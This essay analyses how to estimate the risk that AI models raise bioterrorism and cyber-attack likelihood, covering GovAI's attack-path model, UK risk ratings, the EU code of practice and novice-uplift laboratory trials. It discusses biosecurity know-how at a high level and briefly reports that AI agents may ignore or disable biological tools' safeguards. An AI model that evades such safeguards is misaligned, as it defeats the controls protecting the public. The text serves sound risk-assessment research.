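Ranking dangers is also difficult. Suppose a model crosses OpenAI's High thresholds for both biology and cyber attacks, and the company has one team of engineers to improve its safeguards. The thresholds show that both problems need attention, but not which to work on first. A successful biological attack might kill far more people, but criminals attack computers every day. The company would start with biology if it ranked the dangers by severity, but might start with either if it ranked them by expected harm.

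A threshold also treats a model just below it very differently from one just above it. Google reduced this problem in April 2026 by adding its tracked level for less severe CBRN harm. Google DeepMind (2025) says its framework aims to address risks "in proportion to their severity". More levels make the response more proportionate to the harm, but they cannot make it proportionate to the risk, which also depends on likelihood.

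### The defenders' answer

Defenders can reply that a threshold is not meant to rank dangers. A company whose model crosses two thresholds must provide adequate safeguards for each before releasing it, and can delay the release if it cannot provide both. Unlike a government dividing a single budget, the company never has to compare AI misuse with a flood. This is a good answer for one company and one model, but it does not help a government decide how much of its own money to spend on AI misuse.

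They can also point out that underestimating the likelihood of an attack can do more harm than overestimating it. If a company adds safeguards against an attack that nobody was planning, it loses some money and annoys some researchers, and it can remove the safeguards later. If it leaves them out because someone wrongly estimated a low probability, the deaths cannot be reversed. This argument supports adding cheap, reversible safeguards early more strongly than it supports a long halt in development, because people may also die for lack of a medicine that the halted model would have helped to find.

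Defenders of this approach can best reply that a capability threshold only starts the assessment. Most models cannot contribute much to a catastrophe, so estimating the likelihood of every conceivable misuse of every model would waste effort. The company first tests for capability to find the few models that can, then examines the remaining risk. Google's framework explicitly includes the likelihood of misuse at this second stage.

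On this account, though, the companies have only postponed judging likelihood. When they do judge it, they mostly do so in private and in words such as "acceptable" and "sufficiently". GovAI notes that even Anthropic's risk reports, which it considers valuable for transparency, rely largely on the company's own account. A published range for the likelihood of an attack, however wide, would show outsiders whether a company had released a model because it thought an attack was very unlikely or because it thought the benefits were very large. Capability tests alone do not supply such a range, but GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* proposes a way to derive one from them.

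## The case for modelling the attack path and putting numbers on it

A capability test might show that an AI model lets an extra 10% of science graduates make an influenza virus in a laboratory, but not how much more likely an epidemic becomes, because the graduates would also have to want to cause one, avoid the police and choose a virus that spreads. Luca Righetti, who wrote the GovAI report, splits the attack into stages like these, estimates a number for each and multiplies the numbers.

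Splitting an attack into stages helps because some stages are much easier to estimate than the whole. No lone attacker has ever started an epidemic, so there is no frequency to calculate. But universities publish how many people earn biology doctorates, and historians have a fair idea of how many people natural pandemics kill. Only the stages in between then require guesswork.

Righetti models only attacks in which an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, releases an engineered virus that causes an epidemic. He defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 deaths within three years. Other attackers and weapons would need their own models.

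### Six estimates for a lone attacker

The model has six parameters, and Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups of people:

| Parameter | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors: people worldwide with this education and enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success: share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
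| Operational success: share of those who could also do it in secret and release it | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Radicalisation: people per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Escalation: chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Damage: deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The summary table in the GovAI report labels the operational figures as the share of people who would be caught, but the calculation uses them as success rates. The report also gives the graduates' rate as 33% in one place and 50% in another, but using 50% for both graduates and other people would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic only from about 0.16% to 0.20%.

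The estimate of the number of actors has the best evidence. US universities award about 2,600 relevant doctorates a year. Righetti multiplies this by 16, the number of yearly cohorts still of working age with up-to-date skills, by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to scale from the United States to the world. This gives about 87,000, which he rounds to 100,000 and then raises to 150,000 after checking it against private estimates.

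Laboratory success depends heavily on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that of those who put in one month, about a third would persist for three months and 8% for a year. In a survey of specialists and forecasters, the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year. The few who persist therefore account for most of the successes. An AI model that shortened a graduate's training from three years to two would add little to the risk, because almost everybody would already have given up. To add much, it would have to help people succeed within three to six months.

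Radicalisation has some of the weakest evidence. Righetti looked for past attackers with science degrees who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one. He counted about two in 30 years, or roughly 0.01 per million people per year. For comparison, he puts plots to assassinate US presidents at about 0.1 per million. His figure for graduates, 0.03, lies between the two. He sets the figure for PhDs ten times higher, partly because they are more aware that such an attack is possible and more likely to expect to succeed.

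Righetti estimates the chance of escalation by multiplying three judgements: a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, which he rounds up to 20%. He withholds some of his reasoning here because it could help an attacker. He bases his damage estimate on the record of natural pandemics.

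### From six guesses to a range

Each of these estimates is the middle of a range. For PhDs, the ranges are 40,000 to 400,000 people, 5–50% for laboratory success, 40–100% for operational success, and 0.03 to 3 per million for radicalisation. Multiplying the four lowest values gives a 0.002% yearly chance that someone in this group releases a virus, and multiplying the four highest gives 60%.

Neither extreme is a sensible forecast, because all four estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction at once. Righetti therefore uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each range, with values near the middle more likely, multiplies them, and repeats this 100,000 times. For PhDs, the middle 90% of results run from 0.02% to 6%, a 300-fold range, compared with 25,000-fold between the extremes.

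With all three groups and all six parameters, the model estimates a 0.15% chance of an epidemic each year (90% range 0.02–1.4%) and 2,000 expected deaths a year (range 146–35,000).

Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750, not 2,000, because 0.15% and 2,000 are medians, the middle results of the simulation, while 2.5 million is a mean. Epidemics vary so much in size that the mean is far above the median. Righetti uses a lognormal curve, which is lopsided, for most of his inputs. On that curve, a range from 100,000 to 10 million deaths has a median of only 1 million, but a few enormous epidemics pull the mean up to about 2.5 million. Multiplying 0.15% by the median gives 1,500, which is closer to 2,000. Some gap is expected because the model adds three groups of attackers together, and the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians.

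GovAI uses "expected deaths" for a median, but the term normally means the mean, which is the right figure for an official who wants to save the most lives per pound. If the results follow a lognormal curve with the published range, the mean would be about four times the median of 2,000, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year. An official who compared the median with the average yearly deaths from floods would undervalue protection against the attack.

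### When an AI model becomes a coach

Righetti then asks how the result would change if AI models passed two thresholds, before anyone added safeguards. A model passes the first, which he calls "AI Lab Coach", if a randomised trial finds that its help adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. A model passes the second, "AI Ops Coach", if graduates who have two weeks to write an attack plan with its help get an average score of 7 out of 9 from a panel of judges. In an earlier study, teams that had only the internet averaged 3.5.

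If a model passed both, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a range of 0.15–13%. Median deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of people able to carry out the attack would grow proportionally more, from 89,000 to 981,000, but most of the added people would be graduates and others without PhDs, who are less likely to try than people with PhDs.

The trial would measure only part of this increase. Multiplying the central estimates and adding the changes one at a time shows where the rest comes from:

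| Change to the model | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' rises from 20% to 40%, and other people's from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| Graduates and other people become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

Only the second row follows directly from the trial. The third relies on a judgement that help for graduates would also help everyone else. The last assumes that more people would attempt an attack if they thought it would work, which is plausible, but no laboratory trial can test it. Greater willingness alone would raise the chance only from 0.16% to about 0.20%, because hardly any of the newly willing people could make a virus. It would have a large effect only if many more people were able to make one.

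Righetti found the same interaction when he varied the figures for graduates further. Median deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only their laboratory success rate, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their radicalisation rate, to one per million. When he raised both, median deaths exceeded 100,000 a year.

The second threshold does not change the operational success rate, because Righetti assumes that better plans would raise it about as much as less able people reaching this stage would lower it. The headline result would therefore be much the same for a model that passed only the laboratory test, unless better planning help also made more people willing to try.

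Another scenario adds "Virus Discovery", in which AI helps experts identify a virus that government-appointed judges think could cause an outbreak comparable to Covid-19. The yearly chance rises slightly, to 1.3%, but median deaths reach 52,000 because the epidemics are larger.

### What the reviewers changed

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed a draft and gave their own estimates. Their combined median for the yearly chance was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with a model that passed both thresholds. Their combined median for deaths was 2,000 without AI and 8,000 with such a model. They therefore agreed with Righetti that the risk would rise severalfold, but estimated a smaller increase.

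The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and seen his estimates, which probably drew theirs towards his. The medians also don't show how sharply the reviewers disagreed. Some gave 90% ranges for the same parameter that did not overlap, so at least one of them must have been badly wrong or overconfident.

The specialists' medians are also hard to reconcile with one another. Their median estimates for the chance of an epidemic are 0.2% without AI and 0.6% with it, a threefold rise, but their median estimates for deaths are 5,000 and 7,000, a rise of less than half. The first two thresholds should not make epidemics smaller, so the two increases ought to be similar. They can differ because the median for each question may come from a different person, so a committee that adopts every median can end up with a set of beliefs that none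 of its members holds.

### Placing the estimate on the British matrix

The UK government rates attacks by their chance over two years, so a yearly chance *p* becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)². This puts the estimates in the following bands:

| Estimate | Chance in one year | Chance over two years | UK likelihood band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, without AI | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.3% (0.04–2.8%) | 2 (range 1–3) |
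| Righetti, both thresholds passed | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 2.0% (0.3–24%) | 3 (range 2–4) |
| Reviewers, without AI | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.2% (0.02–2.0%) | Border of 1 and 2 (range 1–3) |
| Reviewers, both thresholds passed | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 1.2% (0.2–6.5%) | 3 (range from the border of 1 and 2 to 4) |

On Righetti's figures, passing the thresholds moves the attack from band 2 to band 3. But each of his ranges covers three of the five bands, and both include bands 2 and 3, so an assessor who knew only that the attack belonged in one of those two bands could not tell whether AI had made any difference. The sevenfold increase is better supported than either band placement, because many of the uncertainties, such as the number of PhDs, affect both estimates in the same way.

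The impact grade would probably be 5 in every case, even with the extra deaths from Virus Discovery.

The estimate also covers the whole world, whereas the register covers only the UK, which has a little under 1% of the world's population. If deaths were spread evenly, an epidemic that killed 10,000 people worldwide would kill about 80 in the UK, which is band 3 for deaths. It would have to kill about 120,000 worldwide to pass 1,000 in the UK and reach band 5. Some outbreaks would also die out before reaching the country. The likelihood that this kind of attack causes a catastrophe in the UK must therefore be lower than the worldwide figure, though not 100 times lower, since a virus released in another country could easily reach London.

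Readers also cannot compare the result with the register's published position for larger-scale CBRN attacks, because that position is an average over several kinds of attack and Righetti estimates the chance of only one.

### Linking benchmark scores to an attack

Righetti assumes a trial result and works out its consequences. Companies usually have a benchmark score instead, which is cheaper to get than a trial result (a benchmark is a standard set of test tasks). Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to turn such scores into probabilities for one step of a cyber attack in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*.

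Their scenario has a criminal gang attacking a large US company. They chose the step of creating and installing malicious software, which they assumed the gang could do 25% of the time without AI. They showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from a benchmark called Cybench, in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had needed seven minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success if that were the hardest task its AI model could solve. Each expert wrote down an estimate, discussed it with their group and then revised it.

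The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models then available and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. If nothing else about the attack changed, a successful attack would be 1.2 to 1.4 times as likely with the available models and 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely with the stronger one. But only seven experts finished, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of them for misunderstanding the question. Some participants also said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had nudged them to raise their estimate each time.

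The more informative result was that the two discussion groups disagreed despite seeing the same scores. One group thought that many gangs have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard technical puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought the same model would hardly help, because real attacks are messier than puzzles. More benchmark tasks of the same kind would not settle the disagreement, as Murray and colleagues point out, but a trial in which people attempt something closer to a real attack might.

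### Cyber attacks, where there are cases to count

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation SaferAI, extends this work to nine complete attack scenarios. It divides the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. The model for each scenario multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does, to give an expected yearly loss in money.

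Because such a model multiplies its factors, the expected loss would slightly more than double if AI raised each of the four by 20%. Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI models of the time increased the loss in seven of their nine scenarios. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, so testing only whether AI makes an attack more likely to succeed could miss much of the added risk.

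Cyber attacks suit this method better than biological ones because they are common. The baseline estimates draw on records of past attacks and on companies' reports about current threats. If a model predicts twice as many ransomware attacks next year and the number stays flat, its builders learn that something is wrong. Righetti's estimate of 0.15% can't be checked this way, because decades without an epidemic attack would fit an estimate of 0.01% just as well. The advantage shrinks for the cyber attacks that matter most for a national register, such as those that shut down the power grid for a long time, because they are also rare.

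Collecting the estimates takes a lot of work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general approach, in which experts estimate each parameter at five levels of AI capability, in two rounds. A model with 30 parameters would need 300 judgements from each expert. In the cyber study, nine experts did this for only one of the nine scenarios, and language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight.

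The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts but often predicted much smaller increases in quantities, such as the number of attackers. They were also less uncertain, especially about more capable AI. Narrower ranges are not an improvement if they exclude the true value. A register that relied on simulated experts could understate both the risk and the uncertainty about it.

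### Risk thresholds and the EU code

A model of the attack path would let a company or regulator set a limit on risk itself. Such a risk threshold could be, for example, that no AI model may raise the yearly chance of an epidemic attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. This is more principled than a capability threshold because it refers directly to the harm people want to avoid, but it is much harder to apply because somebody has to estimate the chance of an attack.

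One compromise is to use the risk threshold to choose the capability threshold and then test only for capability. In Righetti's model, each extra percentage point of graduates who succeed in the laboratory adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, if nothing else changes. A limit of 0.1 points would allow the success rate in a trial to rise by about three percentage points. This rule is usable, but it depends on the radicalisation rate. The same limit would allow a rise of 32 percentage points if the true rate is at the bottom of Righetti's range, but only 0.3 if it is at the top.

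*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which summarises discussions around the 2025 AI Action Summit, warns against the analogy that supporters of risk thresholds often draw with aviation and nuclear power. US regulators require that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely have a chance of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The aviation industry can compare its estimates with experience, because airlines fly many millions of hours a year and engineers can test parts until they break. An AI developer cannot run repeated trials of terrorist attacks to check its estimates of how often they would succeed.

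The European Union still asks developers for estimates. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led its drafting describe the code as a voluntary way to comply with binding obligations in the EU's AI Act.

A developer that signs must work out how each serious risk might unfold and estimate its probability and severity, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The developer must then compare the estimates with measurable risk tiers that it has defined in advance. It must also explain how the tiers guide its decisions about which risks to accept, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

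This goes further than the companies' own frameworks, which mostly leave probability implicit, but it does not require anyone to publish a percentage. The European Commission accepts qualitative estimates, so a developer can call an attack "unlikely" and its impact "high". The tiers can also closely resemble capability thresholds. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has written a template for developers who want to follow the code. The template lists the scale and probability of harm among its principles for judging whether a risk is unacceptable, but its example for cyber attacks describes what a model can do on its own and gives no probability. A company could therefore meet the code's requirements without resolving any of the uncertainties in Righetti's model.

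### Whether the numbers lend guesses authority

Running 100,000 simulations can make a percentage look like a measurement, but it adds no evidence to the guesses that went in. GovAI gives the top of one range as 12.75%, although nobody could say whether 12% or 13% was closer to the truth. An official who reads only the summary may remember "1%" and forget the range. Murray and colleagues recognise this risk and advise against using their exact figures for decisions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the whole field as resting on a small number of publications.

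The ranges can also be too narrow, because a simulation reflects only the uncertainties its author put into it. If people who succeed in the laboratory are also unusually good at avoiding detection, the two stages are not independent. Righetti corrects for this by manually raising graduates' chance of operational success, but a model with dozens of parameters may contain many such links that nobody has noticed.

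Brown and Cox would also reject this kind of multiplication, because attackers respond to what defenders do. The model partly addresses that objection, since the number of attempts can rise when an attack becomes easier, and it estimates the size of a danger without predicting which target an attacker will choose. It does not show what attackers would do after a company added safeguards. Some might give up, while others might switch to an older AI model or a different weapon.

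The best reply to the charge of false authority is that a model lets people see how much each disputed assumption affects the result. Two critics might both think that Righetti's figure for AI, a yearly chance of 1.1%, is too high. One believes that AI would not help PhDs, who already know the techniques. Removing that help lowers the chance only to 1.0%, so this disagreement matters little. The other believes that graduates and other people are ten times less likely to attempt an attack than Righetti assumes. That lowers the chance to 0.33%, so this disagreement deserves attention. If the critics had only called the risk "low" and Righetti had called it "moderate", nobody could have told which disagreement mattered.

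The crucial assumption is hard to estimate even once it has been identified. A trial can measure how many graduates succeed in a laboratory, but not how many people want to kill thousands. Righetti suggests that governments could narrow the estimate with private information about foiled or abandoned plots. Intelligence agencies may know of cases that never reached a public database, though they will miss some too.

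A very uncertain estimate can be enough to make a decision. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year at about $100 billion, using a US government figure for the value of a life. Even if that total were 100 times too high, a safeguard that halved the added risk for $100 million a year would be worth buying. Justifying a much more expensive safeguard would require a better estimate.

The reply works only if readers can see the parameters. A government that ran a model like this but published only a single dot on a matrix would lose most of the benefit while still appearing precise. It could publish the least sensitive inputs, such as the number of people with the necessary training, and let reviewers with clearance examine the rest. But even a fully published model estimates only the chance of the attack its author chose to model, and its range does not account for the attackers left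 out.

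## Which attacker and which attack should be rated

A register entry headed "biological attack" could describe one person posting anthrax to a few offices or a state laboratory releasing an engineered virus. Two careful assessors could choose different scenarios and put the entry at opposite ends of the matrix. Righetti modelled individuals and very small groups with no sponsor. Other specialists would start with states that have weapons programmes, or with the kinds of chemical attack that already happen.

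### How the scenario sets the rating

These invented figures show how far four biological attacks on the UK could differ on the British scales, counting only deaths for impact:

| Attack | Chance in two years | Deaths | Likelihood band | Impact band | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker, agent that does not spread | 6% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Organised group, agent that does not spread | 1.5% | 300 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |
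| Lone attacker, contagious virus | 0.1% | 50,000 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Organised group, contagious virus | 0.3% | 50,000 | 2 | 5 | 150 |

If the agent is not contagious, the death toll depends on how much of it the attackers can make and how widely they can scatter it, so a group can kill many more people than an individual. A contagious virus spreads mostly on its own, so one person who managed to release it might cause as many deaths as a group.

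How much AI helps also depends on the attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still have to do the physical work. Organised groups can pool their skills and turn the same information into a working operation. Insiders already have access to materials and can get round checks, so safeguards on an AI model do less to stop them. States may gain the least proportionally because they already have experts, but a small improvement to a large programme could matter more than a big improvement to a beginner's chances.

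With the table's figures, for example, if AI tripled the lone attacker's chance of releasing the virus, expected deaths would rise by 100 and the attack would move up one likelihood band. If AI only doubled the group's chance, expected deaths would rise by 150, but the attack would stay in the same band, so the matrix would show only the smaller increase.

AI that advises beginners mostly raises the likelihood of an attack, while software that helps experts design a deadlier virus mostly raises the impact. The British matrix can show the increase in likelihood but not the increase in impact, because a virus that kills 50,000 people is already in the top impact band.

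### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

There are very few past attacks to guide the choice of which attacker to rate. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) write in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters of 2001 helped shape today's rules on biological safety.

Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a large scale and had money, premises and members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in and around Tokyo, but caused no known deaths. It then turned to sarin, a nerve agent, and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

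The sender of the anthrax letters seems to have had the skill that Aum lacked. US investigators concluded that he was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, though he died before any trial. His aims are less clear. Some of the letters told their readers to take penicillin, which suggests he may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible.

Aum therefore wanted to kill thousands but lacked the ability, while the letter writer had the ability but apparently didn't want to kill on that scale. People who doubt the danger can point out that intent and ability have rarely been combined, and that a rich and determined group failed badly. People who worry about AI can answer that Aum was short of technical advice, which AI could supply.

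Two cases are not enough to establish either reading. A good adviser might have caught some of Aum's technical mistakes, but nobody knows whether the cult would have listened. Its switch to sarin is more informative, since it suggests that a group that fails to make a biological weapon may pick an easier weapon. If AI made biological weapons easier to make, such a group might not switch. Neither anthrax nor botulinum toxin spreads readily between people, so these cases are weak evidence about anyone's ability to start an epidemic.

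### Visible threats and imagined ones

Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, argue that hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapon attacks dominate the headlines and draw attention away from chemical and biological threats that already exist. Russia is using chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine, and the Chinese military is rethinking biological warfare.

Arnold and Mauroni see this as a repeat of what happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when speculative scenarios, often by people from other fields, drew attention away from the specialists on these weapons. When the 2003 invasion of Iraq turned up no such weapons, policymakers lost interest, although Russia, Syria, North Korea and Iran went on developing and using them. The US government also shut down much of its formal discussion of the subject. Congress ended an annual report on countering proliferation in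 2013, the Defense Department closed an advisory committee in 2019, and an annual military conference stopped after 2023. Arnold and Mauroni want officials to use data on current weapons trends more often in their decisions.

This is a strong argument about how specialists should spend their time. Adding a scenario to a register takes almost no effort, but a government with only a few specialists cannot have them study an imagined virus and a real choking agent at the same time. The argument is weaker for ratings, because an attack that has happened is not always a bigger danger than one that has not. Russia's use of chloropicrin in Ukrainian trenches shows that it is willing to use chemicals in a war, but that is not much evidence about an attack on a city elsewhere.

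The comparison between attacks depends on very small probabilities. A chemical attack with a 10% chance of killing 20 people would cause two expected deaths. An engineered virus that would kill a million people causes 100 expected deaths if its chance is 1 in 10,000, but only one if its chance is 1 in a million. The virus is 50 times as important as the chemical attack in the first case and half as important in the second. The British register would put both cases in the same cell, because its lowest likelihood band covers everything under 0.2%.

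CLTR wanted British assessors to consider what is feasible in future. It has the stronger argument on timing, because past cases reflect the obstacles that attackers faced at the time. But "feasible in future" excludes very little unless assessors also specify by what date and for which attackers.

In its annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) concentrates on direct and serious threats over the next year. It lists weapons of mass destruction among its top concerns for the US homeland, together with drug trafficking, terrorism and competition between major powers. Defense One (2026) reported that AI is far more prominent than in the 2024 and 2025 assessments, but more as an influence on other threats than as a threat of its own. The British government similarly treats AI as a chronic risk.

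A one-year outlook suits agencies whose best evidence is about groups and programmes that exist now. It gives more weight to the threats Arnold and Mauroni have in mind. A government cannot decide from it alone whether to prepare for an attack that might become possible in 2030.

### Trials with beginners

Whether a lone beginner belongs in the register depends partly on how much AI helps, which researchers can test. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence in late 2024 and found it thin, with much of the research speculative or based on immature methods. They concluded that the language models and biological design tools of the time posed no immediate risk. In one early experiment, students with no scientific training got chatbots to help them plan an attack, but the experiment didn't test how they would have done with a search engine. Later studies made that comparison and found no statistically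 significant gain from using chatbots.

Peppin and colleagues also objected that finding information is only an early stage of an attack. They wanted studies of the whole chain, including skills, materials and laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues have since run the largest laboratory trial, which they describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers work done entirely on a computer, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory pilot. The table sets these beside two of the studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed:

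| Trial | Participants | AI models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 45 | Not named | Plan a biological attack | No significant gain from AI |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | GPT-4 | Find information for making a biological threat | No significant gain |
| Anthropic pilot, 2024 | 8 | A version of Claude | Basic laboratory procedures | No evidence of a gain |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | 57 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Opus 4 and others | Biology problems on a computer | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
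| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Laboratory steps for making a virus | 5.2% finished the core steps with AI, 6.6% without |

The RAND study is now mainly of historical interest. Some participants had a language model and the internet, others had only the internet, and researchers scored the attack plans they wrote. The two sets of plans scored about equally well. That was a fair reason for calm about the models of 2023, but it isn't evidence about models released three years later. The study also didn't require participants to make anything.

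By mid-2025, planning trials had produced different results. Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a gain of 2.5 times for Opus 4 and 1.7 times for the smaller Sonnet 4.

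Anthropic added stronger safeguards when it released Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. It called the safeguards a precaution and described the danger as low in probability and high in impact. The company acknowledges that a better plan is not enough to produce a weapon. An attacker would also need materials, practical skill and persistence.

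#### The largest laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues tested the practical skill. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use AI models as well as the internet, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Nobody taught the participants techniques or told them which materials to choose. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

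Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed all three tasks. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through each procedure before stopping. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (which would mean AI made success less likely) to 2.62.

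The trial is more informative about large effects. A rough calculation from the nine successes gives a 95% range for AI's effect on the completion rate for the core tasks, from a drop of about 10 percentage points to a gain of 7. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, set the first threshold in his model at a gain of 10 points over three months. The people and tasks in the trial were not identical to those in his threshold, but mid-2025 models probably fell short of it. Specialists and superforecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to finish.

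METR (2026) reports that the trial's result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. It also warns that the trial tested only one threat model, a beginner attempting laboratory work, and may have underestimated what AI can do. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and a determined attacker might learn to use the models better than the volunteers did. In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attack would be, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into one project.

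The result also shows why scores from computer exercises are a poor substitute for laboratory trials. Participants in *LLM Novice Uplift* used models of the same generation, and their accuracy more than tripled. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change in accuracy.) In the laboratory, much the same models made no measurable difference to whether participants finished. An assessor who had seen only the computer results would have overrated the attack.

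#### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Better models may not help beginners much if their poor laboratory results were due to clumsiness. But if the beginners failed because the models gave them wrong answers, newer models could change the result.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and chat records for the DNA task, in which people had to choose the right pieces from a list before assembling them at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group who requested the right pieces, of whom 12 (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and used them. Only 29 went into their last attempt with both the right pieces and the right method. The success rate among those 29 was 41%, so practical skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed.

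Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. If good advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to choose correctly, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic because the 29 who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. The estimate is a reason to repeat the trial with newer models, but it can't replace a new trial.

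Specialists disagree about how far a lack of practical skill protects the public. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) divide this knowledge by how long it takes to learn. A beginner can learn to handle liquids and keep samples sterile within weeks, even without supervision, but diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. They believe the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. Sundaram, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, however, sees a significant bottleneck in moving from a design on a screen to repeated physical testing.

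The trials partly support each of them. All eight people in Anthropic's pilot did surprisingly well at basic procedures, and more than half of the internet-only group in the Boston trial learned to grow cells. But about 94% of all participants in the Boston trial failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks. Individual skills may be quick to learn, but performing them in sequence may still be hard because one mistake can ruin the rest.

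### Experts, design tools and agents

None of this shows how much AI helps an experienced scientist. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) describes two dangers of AI agents operating specialised biological software. An agent could choose the software, run it and explain the output, which would let less skilled people use it. It could also combine several tools into a longer process and help experts design something more dangerous than they could alone.

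The forum says that an agent and a biological tool may be able to do things together that neither can do alone. The Global Risk Index scores tools, and AI companies mostly test models, so both could miss a danger that comes from the combination. The forum adds that agents may ignore or disable a tool's built-in safeguards, or use published papers to recreate part of a tool that its developers have restricted.

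The brief calls these concerns preliminary, and most of its claims are about what agents "may" do. The evidence that agents can do some of the computer work is firmer. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested eight leading models on practical molecular biology tasks, such as designing DNA sequences and writing instructions for a laboratory robot, and compared them with 175 hours of work by human experts. The agents matched or beat the experts. *ABC-Bench* also checked one of the tasks in a real laboratory, but the Boston trial showed that doing well on a computer does not guarantee results in the laboratory.

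The evidence is weakest for expert attackers, who could do the most damage, because a laboratory trial with experts would be much harder to run than one with beginners. METR points out that expert teams are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define when the work is new, and that such research would need closer supervision.

#### What one company has seen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) adds evidence about how scientists have actually used its models. The company writes that tests clearly showed its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give that assurance about its current models, so it restricts many biology questions on the newest ones.

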